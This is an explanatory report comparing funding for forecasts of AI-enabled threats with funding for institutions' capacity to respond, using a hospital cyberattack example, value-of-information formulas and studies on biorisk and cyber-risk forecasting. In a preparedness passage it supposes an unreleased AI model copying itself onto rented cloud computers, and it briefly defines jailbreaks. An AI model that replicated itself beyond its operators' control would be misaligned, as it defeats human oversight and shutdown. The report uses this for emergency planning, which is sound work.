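# Better Forecasts of AI Threats or Stronger Capacity to Respond: Comparing the Two Investments

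## What are the two investments, and how do they differ?

Artificial intelligence can help people commit harmful acts they lack the skill to carry out alone, such as breaking into a company's network or making a dangerous pathogen. Some researchers also expect some AI systems to escape their operators' control. Governments, companies and charitable funders pay for protection against these threats. They can invest in forecasts, so that people learn earlier and more precisely what is coming, or in responsiveness, so that institutions act on warnings in time. A funder with only one more grant to give has to choose between the two, and some funders already have. In February 2026, the funder Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, and later that month it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund.

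### From threat to protection

A forecast is a stated probability or range for a future event or quantity, which people can later check against what happened. Forecasters insist on numbers because a word like "probably" can mean 60% or 90%, as Coefficient Giving points out. Forecast accuracy has two parts. Events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time, and likely events should get clearly higher probabilities than unlikely ones.

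A warning is a forecast or assessment delivered to someone who could act on it, with the aim of getting them to act. Johnathan Proctor, a warning specialist on the staff of the US Joint Chiefs, sets a stricter test in *The Warning Renaissance* (2024). A warning must be explicit enough for the recipient to recognise it as one, reach someone with the authority to act, persuade that person of the danger and prompt a decision. Publishing a probability on a public website does not meet that test.

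Much has to go right after a forecast for it to prevent harm. Suppose a hospital network runs all its hospitals on shared computer systems, and a security adviser warns its managers that AI tools may soon let unskilled attackers break in. Keeping patients safe from that threat takes seven steps.

| Link | In the hospital network | Investment that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Researchers notice that AI tools are getting better at exploiting flaws in hospital software | Forecasting |
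| Estimate | Forecasters put a probability and a date range on attacks by unskilled people | Forecasting |
| Communicate | The adviser tells the managers, in terms they can use | Both |
| Believe | The managers accept that the danger is real and concerns their own hospitals | Both, and people disagree about how much each helps |
| Decide | The managers choose what to do and accept the cost | Responsiveness (will) |
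| Act | Technicians patch software, wall off critical systems and copy the records | Responsiveness (capacity) |
| Act effectively | The defences hold, or the wards keep treating patients while the computers are down | Responsiveness (capacity) |

Most research on the middle of the chain concerns natural hazards and industrial accidents. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews how people respond to official warnings of an accident at a nuclear power plant. They hear the warning, work out what it means, judge whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, then decide what to do and act. They typically repeat the sequence with each new piece of information. People can interpret the same warning differently at the second step, since one person takes a 50% chance as near certainty and another as rather unlikely. During the Three Mile Island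 accident, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

Professionals misread warnings too. Argentina's weather service gave a group of decision-makers the same written warning and asked each of them to draw it on a map of the country. The drawings, reproduced in *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022), differed widely. Better forecasts would not have solved this problem, and the service turned to map displays, traffic-light colours and published thresholds.

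Whether people believe a warning depends heavily on who gives it. Mileti and Peek report that people more readily believe a warning that comes from a mix of scientists, reputable organisations and public officials, and that people who suspect inaccuracy or concealment may stop believing the source altogether. Belief depends on perceived accuracy, so a forecaster's excellent record doesn't help if people don't know about it. Even when people believe a warning, they tend to check with others before they act, which delays the response to any hazard. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls this habit milling. Much of this research concerns residents who face a danger within hours or days. Hospital managers who hear about an attack that may come next year have more time to check the warning, but also to put it aside.

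### What forecasting money buys

Forecasting money pays for several different products. Expert panels ask specialists for probabilities, often surveying the same people at intervals, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Tournaments score many participants on the same questions, and organisers use the scores to find superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. In prediction markets, people bet on an event and the price serves as a probability. Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do now, for instance whether it helps a novice get into a protected network. Trend models extend measured progress into the future, and scenarios describe how events might unfold.

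Evaluations and scenarios don't fit neatly in this list, because neither produces a probability that can be scored. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) treat evaluations as tripwires. A developer or government commits in advance to take a particular measure if a test result passes a set threshold. They also use scenarios, without assigning them likelihoods, to work out what a government would need to be able to do. A funder who pays for evaluations or scenarios may therefore be funding part of a response.

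Forecasting has received substantial funding for a small field. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a former top-ranked forecaster on the market site Manifold, estimates that nearly $100 million has come from effective altruists, donors who try to give where a gift does the most good. It also estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute has received tens of millions of dollars and that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, receives millions a year. Other grants went to training, software tools and a programming language. The forecaster objects that funders mostly paid for platforms and tools, and paid little for teams of forecasters to work on important questions. The institute's chief executive answered that most of its money has gone into AI-focused projects and automating forecasting research, with decision-makers as the eventual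 users.

Governments could invest in forecasting on a larger scale. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) propose that the American and British intelligence communities build a joint system to anticipate coups, invasions and similar events. The work would start with common data standards, then add models that assist analysts, and end with a simulation platform that runs thousands of possible paths to conflict. They expect the system to be expensive, and they attribute much of the technical difficulty to the state of the agencies' data, which more AI research would do little to fix. The system is meant to give earlier notice to the people who must prepare. The hospital network would benefit from a year's notice only if its managers used that year to prepare.

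### What responsiveness money buys

Institutional responsiveness is how likely an institution is to act on a warning, and how quickly and how well it acts. It consists of capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers, tools and plans needed to act, and will, meaning the readiness of those in charge to accept the downsides of acting before harm is certain.

Response capacity includes the staff, equipment and legal powers a government needs in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would notice if this happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom it would consult, and what law would let it order the cloud provider to shut the machines down. Any question nobody can answer points to a gap the government could fill by hiring, buying or legislating. Capacity also includes stockpiles of medicines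 and protective equipment, teams that patch vulnerable software, and exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis. Some measures are cheap. Mileti and Peek suggest practice drills and sports teams, because people who already know each other work together better in an emergency.

Plans also count as response capacity, but they add little without the staff and rehearsals needed to carry them out. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That September, a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services.

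Willingness to act is harder to fund than staff or tools. Even if the hospital managers have the technicians and tools, they still have to cancel appointments while scanners are offline and explain the expense to their board, all for an attack that may never come. A funder can hire technicians at a known wage, but can only try to persuade the managers to accept the disruption and expense, by paying for briefings or advocacy.

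Leaders also have reasons to hesitate that a grant does not remove. Proctor, drawing on Clarke and Eddy, points out that a leader who acts on a false warning risks looking like a dupe and may fare worse than the expert who gave it. Acting on a true warning may earn no credit, because an averted threat looks like one that never existed. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues blame failures to prevent wars on misaligned incentives and low tolerance for risk more than on weak evidence. They add that current crises draw attention away from dangers that are still abstract.

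Advocates therefore often seek a mandate. If a law required hospitals to patch known flaws within a fixed period, managers would have less to decide and would have to explain any delay. Passing the law still takes political will, but the legislature has to find it only once. In Norway, for example, after intelligence warnings that Russia wanted to acquire sensitive technology by buying companies, lawmakers gave the government broad powers to intervene in activities that threatened national security. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop the sale of the engine maker Bergen Engines to a Russian-linked buyer.

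Greater capacity can also reduce the will needed to make a decision. Scolobig and colleagues note that while confidence in a warning is low, it may still be worth taking "no regrets" steps, which cost little and prepare for more disruptive ones. A hospital that has tested its backups and practised working on paper loses less when it shuts a system down, so its managers can act on weaker evidence.

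### How warnings fail

Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie distinguish two types of intelligence failure, according to Proctor's (2025) review of their *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*. In a Type A failure, an intelligence service fails to detect a threat or to warn of it. In a Type B failure, the service gives a warning but policymakers do not act. In the hospital example, the failure is Type A if nobody tells the managers about the new tools, and Type B if the adviser tells them and they file the memo without acting on it.

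Type A can occur even when intelligence services have relevant information. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli services had intelligence on training assaults against replicas of military installations and on operatives lining the border, yet they failed to warn, as the head of military intelligence admitted. Grønning and Stenslie's *Born to Warn*, from the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, attributes the failure to a mistaken assumption that Hamas would hold back. More data would have been interpreted under the same assumption. *Born to Warn* also describes a case that fits Type B, from the early weeks of COVID-19, when American leaders mistrusted their intelligence services and ignored reports of a deadly respiratory virus spreading in China.

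The warning-response gap is a pattern in which correct warnings of a threat lead to little or no action. Monnier and colleagues find it throughout conflict prevention and trace it to both halves of responsiveness. Sometimes the means to respond quickly are not in place. At other times there is too little political will, or nobody in particular is accountable.

Inaction alone does not prove a Type B failure, however. Grønning and Stenslie count a conscious, informed decision not to mobilise as a sufficient response, so hospital managers who study the warning and judge the risk tolerable have not failed in this sense, even if they prove wrong. The A and B labels also do not cover false alarms. American warnings about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist preceded an invasion and a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. *Born to Warn* adds that false alarms also do slower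 harm, because decision-makers who have heard them trust the next warning less. Poor accuracy can therefore reduce responsiveness years later.

"Type B" also doesn't identify which part of the warning process failed. Ikani (2026), in *Heed the warning*, prefers to grade warning performance along a spectrum, because often only some parts of the process fail while others work well. In the fall of Kabul in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the coup in Niger in 2023, NATO's decisive shortcoming was that its members did not bring their differing views together into a consensus they could act on.

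### The bottleneck argument and the credibility reply

A bottleneck is the step in a chain where money spent on improvement would raise the final result most. Given the odds and the costs, one hospital network can calculate which step that is, but funders and researchers disagree about which step it is for AI threats in general.

According to the bottleneck argument, more accurate forecasts achieve little while the institutions that receive warnings lack the capacity or the will to act. Policymakers often ignore predictions, as fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* observes. On this argument, the next dollar should go to response capacity, because usable warnings already exist and too few people are in a position to act on them.

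The credibility reply is that institutions fail to act largely because the people in charge do not agree that the threat is real, and that forecasters with a public, checkable record can build that agreement. On this view, money spent on accuracy improves the estimate and also makes those people more likely to believe in the threat and more willing to act, so a funder who cuts forecasting may weaken the response too.

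## When is an extra dollar worth more on the forecast than on the response?

The bottleneck argument and the credibility reply differ on how much harm a better forecast averts when few people act on it, and on how many more people act because the forecast is better. Decision theory's standard measure of a forecast's worth is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves because someone can use that information to decide. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits its best-known form, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), to the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea further in the 1960s.

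EVPI sets a ceiling on what any forecast can be worth. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines it, in slightly different notation, as:

EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]

NB is the net benefit of an action, E is an average over everything the decision-maker is unsure about, and max means choosing the best action. With perfect information, the decision-maker learns the truth before choosing, so the maximum is taken inside the average. Without it, they choose the action with the best average result. If the same action is best whatever the truth is, the two sides are equal and perfect information is worth nothing. The guide's example is a health policy worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes. If every plausible estimate lay between 700 and 900, the minister would adopt the policy anyway, so a study that found the exact number would not help.

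### The threshold for acting

Meteorologists use a simpler version of this reasoning, the cost-loss rule. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from bad weather. Protection costs C whatever the weather, while going without it costs pL on average, where p is the probability of bad weather. The user should therefore protect whenever p is greater than C/L. Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a council with those costs should grit at a 13% chance of ice, even though ice won't form on most such nights.

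Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital network faces a 10% chance each year of a serious attack that would cost it $100 million. Protection costs $2 million a year and would halve the loss, so the avoidable loss is $50 million. Protection is worth buying when the probability of an attack times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of protection. Here, 10% of $50 million is $5 million, which is more than $2 million, so the managers should buy it. They should keep buying it unless the probability falls below 4% ($2 million divided by $50 million).

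A forecast has decision value only if it can move someone's probability estimate across that threshold. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 30% chance of attack in one year out of five and a 5% chance in the other four. This is far more informative than a flat 10%, but both probabilities are above the 4% threshold, so the managers protect every year with or without the forecast, and it saves them nothing. If protection cost $8 million, the threshold would be 16%. The managers would then protect only in the 30% years, and the forecast would save them an average of $1.4 million a year.

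The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a little information may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why: each action is the best one over a range of beliefs, so information that moves a belief slightly within that range changes no choice. Whitmeyer also proves that if someone selects the information to suit the decision, even a small amount has positive value, and further amounts bring constant or diminishing returns. If the information suits the decision as badly as possible, the first amounts are almost always worthless. A funder with a small budget can therefore get a useful forecast by commissioning it around one known decision and its threshold, while general improvements in accuracy may have to be large before they change what anyone does.

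Forecasts tend to help most when the threshold is close to the event's ordinary frequency, because the user then has the least reason to prefer one action over the other. In Richardson's study of a yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the savings from perfect forecasts, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) found the same pattern for power companies deciding when to send out repair crews, with value peaking at a ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the outages. For the hospital network, forecasts are worth most when protection costs $5 million, which makes the threshold equal to the 10% attack rate. A perfect forecast would then save $4.5 million a year, compared with $1.8 million when protection costs $2 million.

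Further evidence from weather forecasting suggests that accuracy scores are an unreliable measure of a forecast's value. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and selling wind power. Some differences between the models appeared only in the costs of the decisions, and the models' ranking could change even between similar tasks. The simulated users always chose the cheapest action given the forecast, so the mismatch between accuracy and value was not caused by users ignoring warnings.

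The other result is that a forecast's value depends on what the recipient already knows. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues built the forecasts that an Indian government programme sent to 38 million farmers in 2025, and describe them in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026). In one region, the chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June is 9% based on the historical calendar alone, but 42% for a farmer who can see that they have not started by then. A forecaster who measures improvement against the 9% will therefore exaggerate how much the farmer gains. Aitken and colleagues recommend checking whether recipients change their decisions, which is easier to measure than the eventual harvest and shows whether the forecast had value for them, provided they understand it.

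### The hospital calculation

So far the managers have acted whenever they should. Now suppose they act on only a random one in five of those occasions, and never protect when they should not. The table shows the network's expected yearly cost, including protection and attack losses. "Full action" means the managers always do what the available information recommends.

| Situation | Protection costs $2m (threshold 4%) | Protection costs $8m (threshold 16%) |
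|---|---|---|
| Never protected | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Always protected | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Perfect forecast, full action | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| **Starting point: no better forecast, acts one time in five** | **9.4** | **10.0** |
| Perfect forecast, still one in five | 9.04 | 9.16 |
| No better forecast, three in five | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Perfect forecast and three in five | 7.12 | 7.48 |
| Perfect forecast and four in five | 6.16 | 6.64 |

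In the first case, protection is cheap. Always protecting costs $2 million and leaves a 10% chance of losing $50 million, so the expected cost is $7 million, $3 million less than doing nothing. A network that acts one time in five gets a fifth of that saving, which brings its expected cost to $9.4 million. A perfect forecast raises the available saving to $4.8 million, but the network still gets only a fifth of it, so its saving grows by $0.36 million. Acting three times in five, with no better forecast, increases the saving by $1.2 million. On these figures, the improved response is worth more than three times as much as the perfect forecast.

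The forecast does so little here partly because, when protection is cheap enough to use every year, even a perfect forecast prevents no additional damage from attacks. It only saves the network the $2 million cost of protection in the nine years out of ten when no attack comes. A funder who cares about harm to patients, and little about the hospital's budget, would value the forecast even less than the table suggests.

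The result reverses when protection costs $8 million. At a 10% risk the right choice is now to do nothing, so the response investment, which makes the network more likely to make the right choice, gains nothing. A perfect forecast gains $0.84 million even if the managers act on only one warning in five. If they act on three in five, the gain triples to $2.52 million. Here the extra responsiveness is valuable only with the forecast, because the managers need the forecast to know when to act.

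Responsiveness can even do harm in this case if it means a general eagerness to act. If the managers responded to a 10% risk by paying for protection in three years out of five, their expected cost would rise to $11.8 million.

The zero assumes that greater responsiveness means acting more often at the same price, but some spending on capacity makes protection cheaper. If the network rehearsed shutdowns and bought better backups until protecting itself cost $2 million a year instead of $8 million, the threshold would fall from 16% to 4%. Protecting would then be right at the existing 10% risk, even without a better forecast. If the network still acted only one time in five, it would gain $0.6 million before subtracting the cost of the preparations, fairly close to the $0.84 million gain from a perfect forecast.

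Health economists have studied the same choice since the 2000s, because a health service can pay for research on a treatment or for efforts to get doctors to follow existing evidence. *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) compares four situations that combine current or perfect information with current or perfect implementation, where implementation is the share of patients treated as the evidence recommends. The paper applies the comparison to three treatments that Britain's health-guidance body, NICE, had assessed.

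| Treatment | Patients treated as recommended | Most that better information could gain | Most that better implementation could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat, for obesity | 50% | £2.0m | £6.8m |
| Zanamivir, for influenza | 0.3% | £5.6m | £6.6m |
| Not removing healthy wisdom teeth | 20% | £0 | £5.7m |

The evidence on wisdom teeth was so clear that further research would have added almost nothing, yet 80% of the eligible patients still had them out. This is a clear example of the bottleneck argument. Fenwick and colleagues also found an equivalent of the expensive-protection case. When a drug is barely worth its price, the value of getting more doctors to prescribe it falls to nothing, while the value of research is large.

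### What makes a step the bottleneck

Influenza had by far the lowest response rate of the three, less than one patient in 200, but information and implementation were worth nearly the same. A low response rate means that many people fail to act, but it doesn't measure how much each would gain by acting, how uncertain the right action is or what it would cost to change their behaviour.

How the links in the chain combine also matters. The economist Jacob Marschak's 1967 lecture *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding* treated these activities as linked steps whose worth depends on the user's final payoff. The simplest model multiplies the fraction achieved at each step. Suppose forecasters warn of 80% of attacks, managers act on 20% of the warnings, and protection then prevents half the loss. Together they avert 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 8%, of the total loss.

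Raising the forecasters' share by ten percentage points, to 90%, brings the share of the loss averted to 9%. Raising the managers' share by ten points, to 30%, brings it to 12%. The response investment gains four times as much because an extra point at one link is multiplied by the strength of all the others. But the better investment also depends on what each improvement costs. If ten points cost $1 million for forecasters and $5 million for managers, forecasting is the better investment even though response is much the weaker link, because each million dollars averts 1% of the loss through forecasting and 0.8% through response.

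In other chains, the weakest step alone sets the result. Suppose security researchers identify 30 dangerous software flaws a month and the hospital's technicians have time to fix six. They would still fix only six if the researchers found 60. More technicians would help until they could fix all 30, after which finding flaws would become the constraint. Here the step with the lowest number is the one to improve, although improving it may cost more than it is worth.

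Yet a shortage of capacity can make accuracy more valuable. Suppose attackers will exploit three of the 30 flaws and nobody knows which. Technicians who pick six at random will fix 0.6 of those three on average. If a forecaster could identify the three, the same technicians would fix them all. Without the forecast, the network would need five times its present capacity to guarantee that result. The forecast adds this much only where people are willing to act but short of capacity. If managers doubt the threat and leave the technicians idle, a better list brings no such benefit.

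Speed also links the two investments. In the study of power companies, the forecast's peak value was about 20% lower five days ahead than one day ahead. A company that needs five days to get its crews in place must rely on the poorer forecast, so spending on faster mobilisation also lets it use a better one. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) separates the losses from slow, delayed and low uptake of a treatment, since a funder may be able to fix one without the others.

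The number of users can matter more than any of these rates. Fenwick and colleagues treat research as a public good, which every future patient can benefit from once someone has paid for it. Perfect information was worth £24 per decision for orlistat and only £6 for zanamivir, but it was worth more in total for zanamivir, an influenza drug with about 895,000 potential patients against orlistat's 83,000. In the hospital example, suppose a perfect forecast cost $20 million a year and any number of networks could use it, while raising action from one in five to three in five cost $1 million at each network. For ten networks with cheap protection, the forecast would gain $3.6 million for its $20 million, and the response investment would gain $12 million for $10 million. For 100 such networks, the forecast would gain $36 million for the same $20 million. That is $1.80 per dollar, against $1.20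 for the response investment, even though the forecast gains much less for each network.

### The two arguments in one formula

Call the share of occasions on which the network acts *r*, and the saving it would make if it always acted *S*. What it actually saves is *r* × *S*. When accuracy improves, *S* rises, and *r* may change too. The gain is then:

gain = (old *r* × rise in *S*) + (rise in *r* × new *S*)

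The left-hand bracket is the direct gain, from better decisions by people who would have acted anyway. The right-hand bracket is the credibility gain, from people who act because the forecast is better.

Under the bottleneck argument, *r*, the share of managers who act, is low and accuracy barely raises it. The credibility gain disappears, leaving only the direct gain, which with cheap protection is 0.2 × $1.8 million, the $0.36 million in the table. Under the credibility reply, *r* itself depends on accuracy. If a perfect forecast raised *r* from 20% to 80%, the credibility gain would be 0.6 × $4.8 million, or $2.88 million, and the total would be $3.24 million. Almost nine-tenths of the benefit would come from persuading more managers to act. The response investment gains $1.2 million, so the forecast could beat it with a much smaller rise in *r*. The two investments break even when the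 forecast raises *r* to 37.5%, because 37.5% of $4.8 million equals 60% of $3 million. If both cost the same, a funder should pay for the forecast if they expect it to raise *r* above that level, and for response if they expect it to fall short.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, model this dependence by adding a compliance rate to the cost-loss rule and letting it fall as false alarms rise. They estimate that Aesop's villagers would lose about $60 of work by running to the hillside and $600 of sheep by staying away when a wolf came, so the boy was right to shout at a 10% chance of a wolf. But nine out of ten such shouts would be false alarms, and the villagers would stop coming. The hospital managers face the same difficulty, because protecting against a 10% annual risk will look unnecessary in nine years out of ten.

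A forecaster can respond by warning less often. Roulston and Smith work out a simple case in which every forecast probability is equally common and acting costs very little compared with the loss. They also assume that the compliance rate equals the warning threshold, so a 30% threshold gets 30% compliance. The best threshold is then about 58%, far above the cost-loss ratio. Britain's weather service used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. A high threshold protects the forecaster's credibility but leaves many real dangers without a warning. A forecaster who is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones can give more true warnings with fewer false ones.

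The flood model in *Socio-meteorology* (2021) also accounts for how false alarms reduce trust in later warnings. Because of this loss of trust, its forecasters need to limit false alarms even when responding to one costs nothing. In the formula, today's accuracy affects next year's *r*, so a single-year calculation will undervalue accuracy.

Both models assume a form for the link between false alarms and action, but Roulston and Smith say its real form is poorly understood. Health economists faced the same problem. Fenwick and colleagues began by assuming that research alone doesn't change the share of patients treated, so it has no value unless someone also pays to change practice. They recognised that this was too strict, and Grimm objects in *Assessing the expected value of research* that current methods ignore how further evidence may itself speed up adoption. Heggie, Boyd and colleagues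 (2024) reviewed 42 studies in *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* and describe several attempts to include this effect, some by making uptake depend on the strength of the evidence and one by asking experts how adoption would spread. That choice considerably changed the estimated value of the research.

The credibility gain can also be negative. Fenwick and colleagues note that readers may misunderstand new findings and move away from the best treatment, leaving patients worse off. A perfect forecast would likewise leave the hospital network worse off than before if action fell below 12.5%, for example because managers stopped paying attention after several quiet years were correctly forecast. Even where accuracy does raise action, there may be cheaper ways to raise it. Fenwick and colleagues doubt that research is necessarily a cost-effective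 way to change what doctors do, and a funder should ask whether forecasts are a cost-effective way to change what managers do. If a drill or a legal duty to patch would persuade the same managers for less, the credibility gain is a reason to fund that instead.

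## How good are forecasts of AI-enabled threats, and can money improve them?

The hospital calculation compared a flat 10% estimate with a perfect forecast. Real forecasts of AI threats fall between the two, and a funder needs to know how wrong they are and how far funding could reduce their errors.

### The biorisk study

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, called it the largest study ever of expert views on how AI might help people use biological weapons.

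Williams and colleagues also asked for conditional forecasts. For each of thirteen AI capabilities, participants estimated the 2028 risk assuming that tests had shown the capability in early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in that scenario, and the generalists' answers were similar.

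Forecasts can also be conditional on policies. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

A government can do the threshold calculation with a pair of forecasts like this. If an influenza epidemic would kill 100,000 people, a 1.25% annual risk means 1,250 expected deaths a year and a 0.4% risk means 400, so the safeguards would prevent 850 deaths a year. A government willing to pay $5 million to prevent one death should then accept safeguards costing up to $4.25 billion a year in this scenario. At $200 million a year, the safeguards would be worth having even if the experts had exaggerated the benefit tenfold,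 so a more accurate forecast would not change the decision. A small error in the forecasts could reverse the decision if the safeguards cost $4 billion a year.

Conditional forecasts don't necessarily show how much risk the condition itself would cause, though. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably have improved at many other things too, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may partly reflect those other abilities. Similarly, a country that passes a screening law may also take biosecurity seriously in other ways. Forecasters asked about a policy should therefore say how much of the change in risk the policy itself would cause. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can score one if its condition is never met.

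The participants' clearest error was about timing. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The research team and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

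This mistake matters for the headline figure. An overall forecast is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is:

0.3% = (*q* × 1.5%) + ((1 − *q*) × the risk without the capability)

Here *q* is the chance that AI matches the virologists by early 2026. The last term can't be negative, so *q* can be at most 20%. This check is rough because the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the 0.3% estimate depended on the capability being unlikely to arrive so soon. Once it had arrived, the same experts' figures implied a risk about five times as high.

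### The tournament's resolved questions

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted threats to humanity and argued about them. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI test results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results.

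| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

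AI improved faster than expected across the board, which contributed to all four results, so they count as fewer than four separate mistakes. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have made these two worse.

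Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

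Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but on AI questions experts gave the actual results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. A similar gap appeared in a series of benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters continued to guess too low. A funder who wants forecasts of AI capabilities should therefore be wary of relying on generalists alone.

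The tournament's organisers also hoped to use short-run accuracy to identify whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far they have not been able to. The most accurate participants held no consistent view of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Forecasts of AI harm in 2026

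More recent forecasts cover a wider range of harms. The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also surveys superforecasters and the public, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which for the experts implies roughly a 31% chance by then. The experts most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

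Many of the other questions had two versions, one for a slow scenario and one for a rapid scenario. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these median expert answers, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

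| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check, because the FBI publishes total reported losses each year (nearly $21 billion for 2025). The catastrophe forecasts mostly record what experts believe, because there are no past catastrophes of that kind to test them against. The experts' estimates depend heavily on the speed of AI progress, which forecasters in the earlier studies got wrong.

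The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. Precise wording makes a forecast checkable, but it can exclude events that matter just as much to its users.

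LEAP's two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress, help a hospital network judge how much to worry. But the network controls only its defences, not the pace of AI progress, and its managers can't work out which defences to buy from a national total for cybercrime losses.

### Models of cyber risk

To connect AI capabilities to particular attacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies four quantities:

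expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of success by further breaking the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. They first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI, using reports of past attacks, and then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model able to do hacking tasks of a given difficulty. For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a process called a Delphi study. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale, which a human expert checked for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total.

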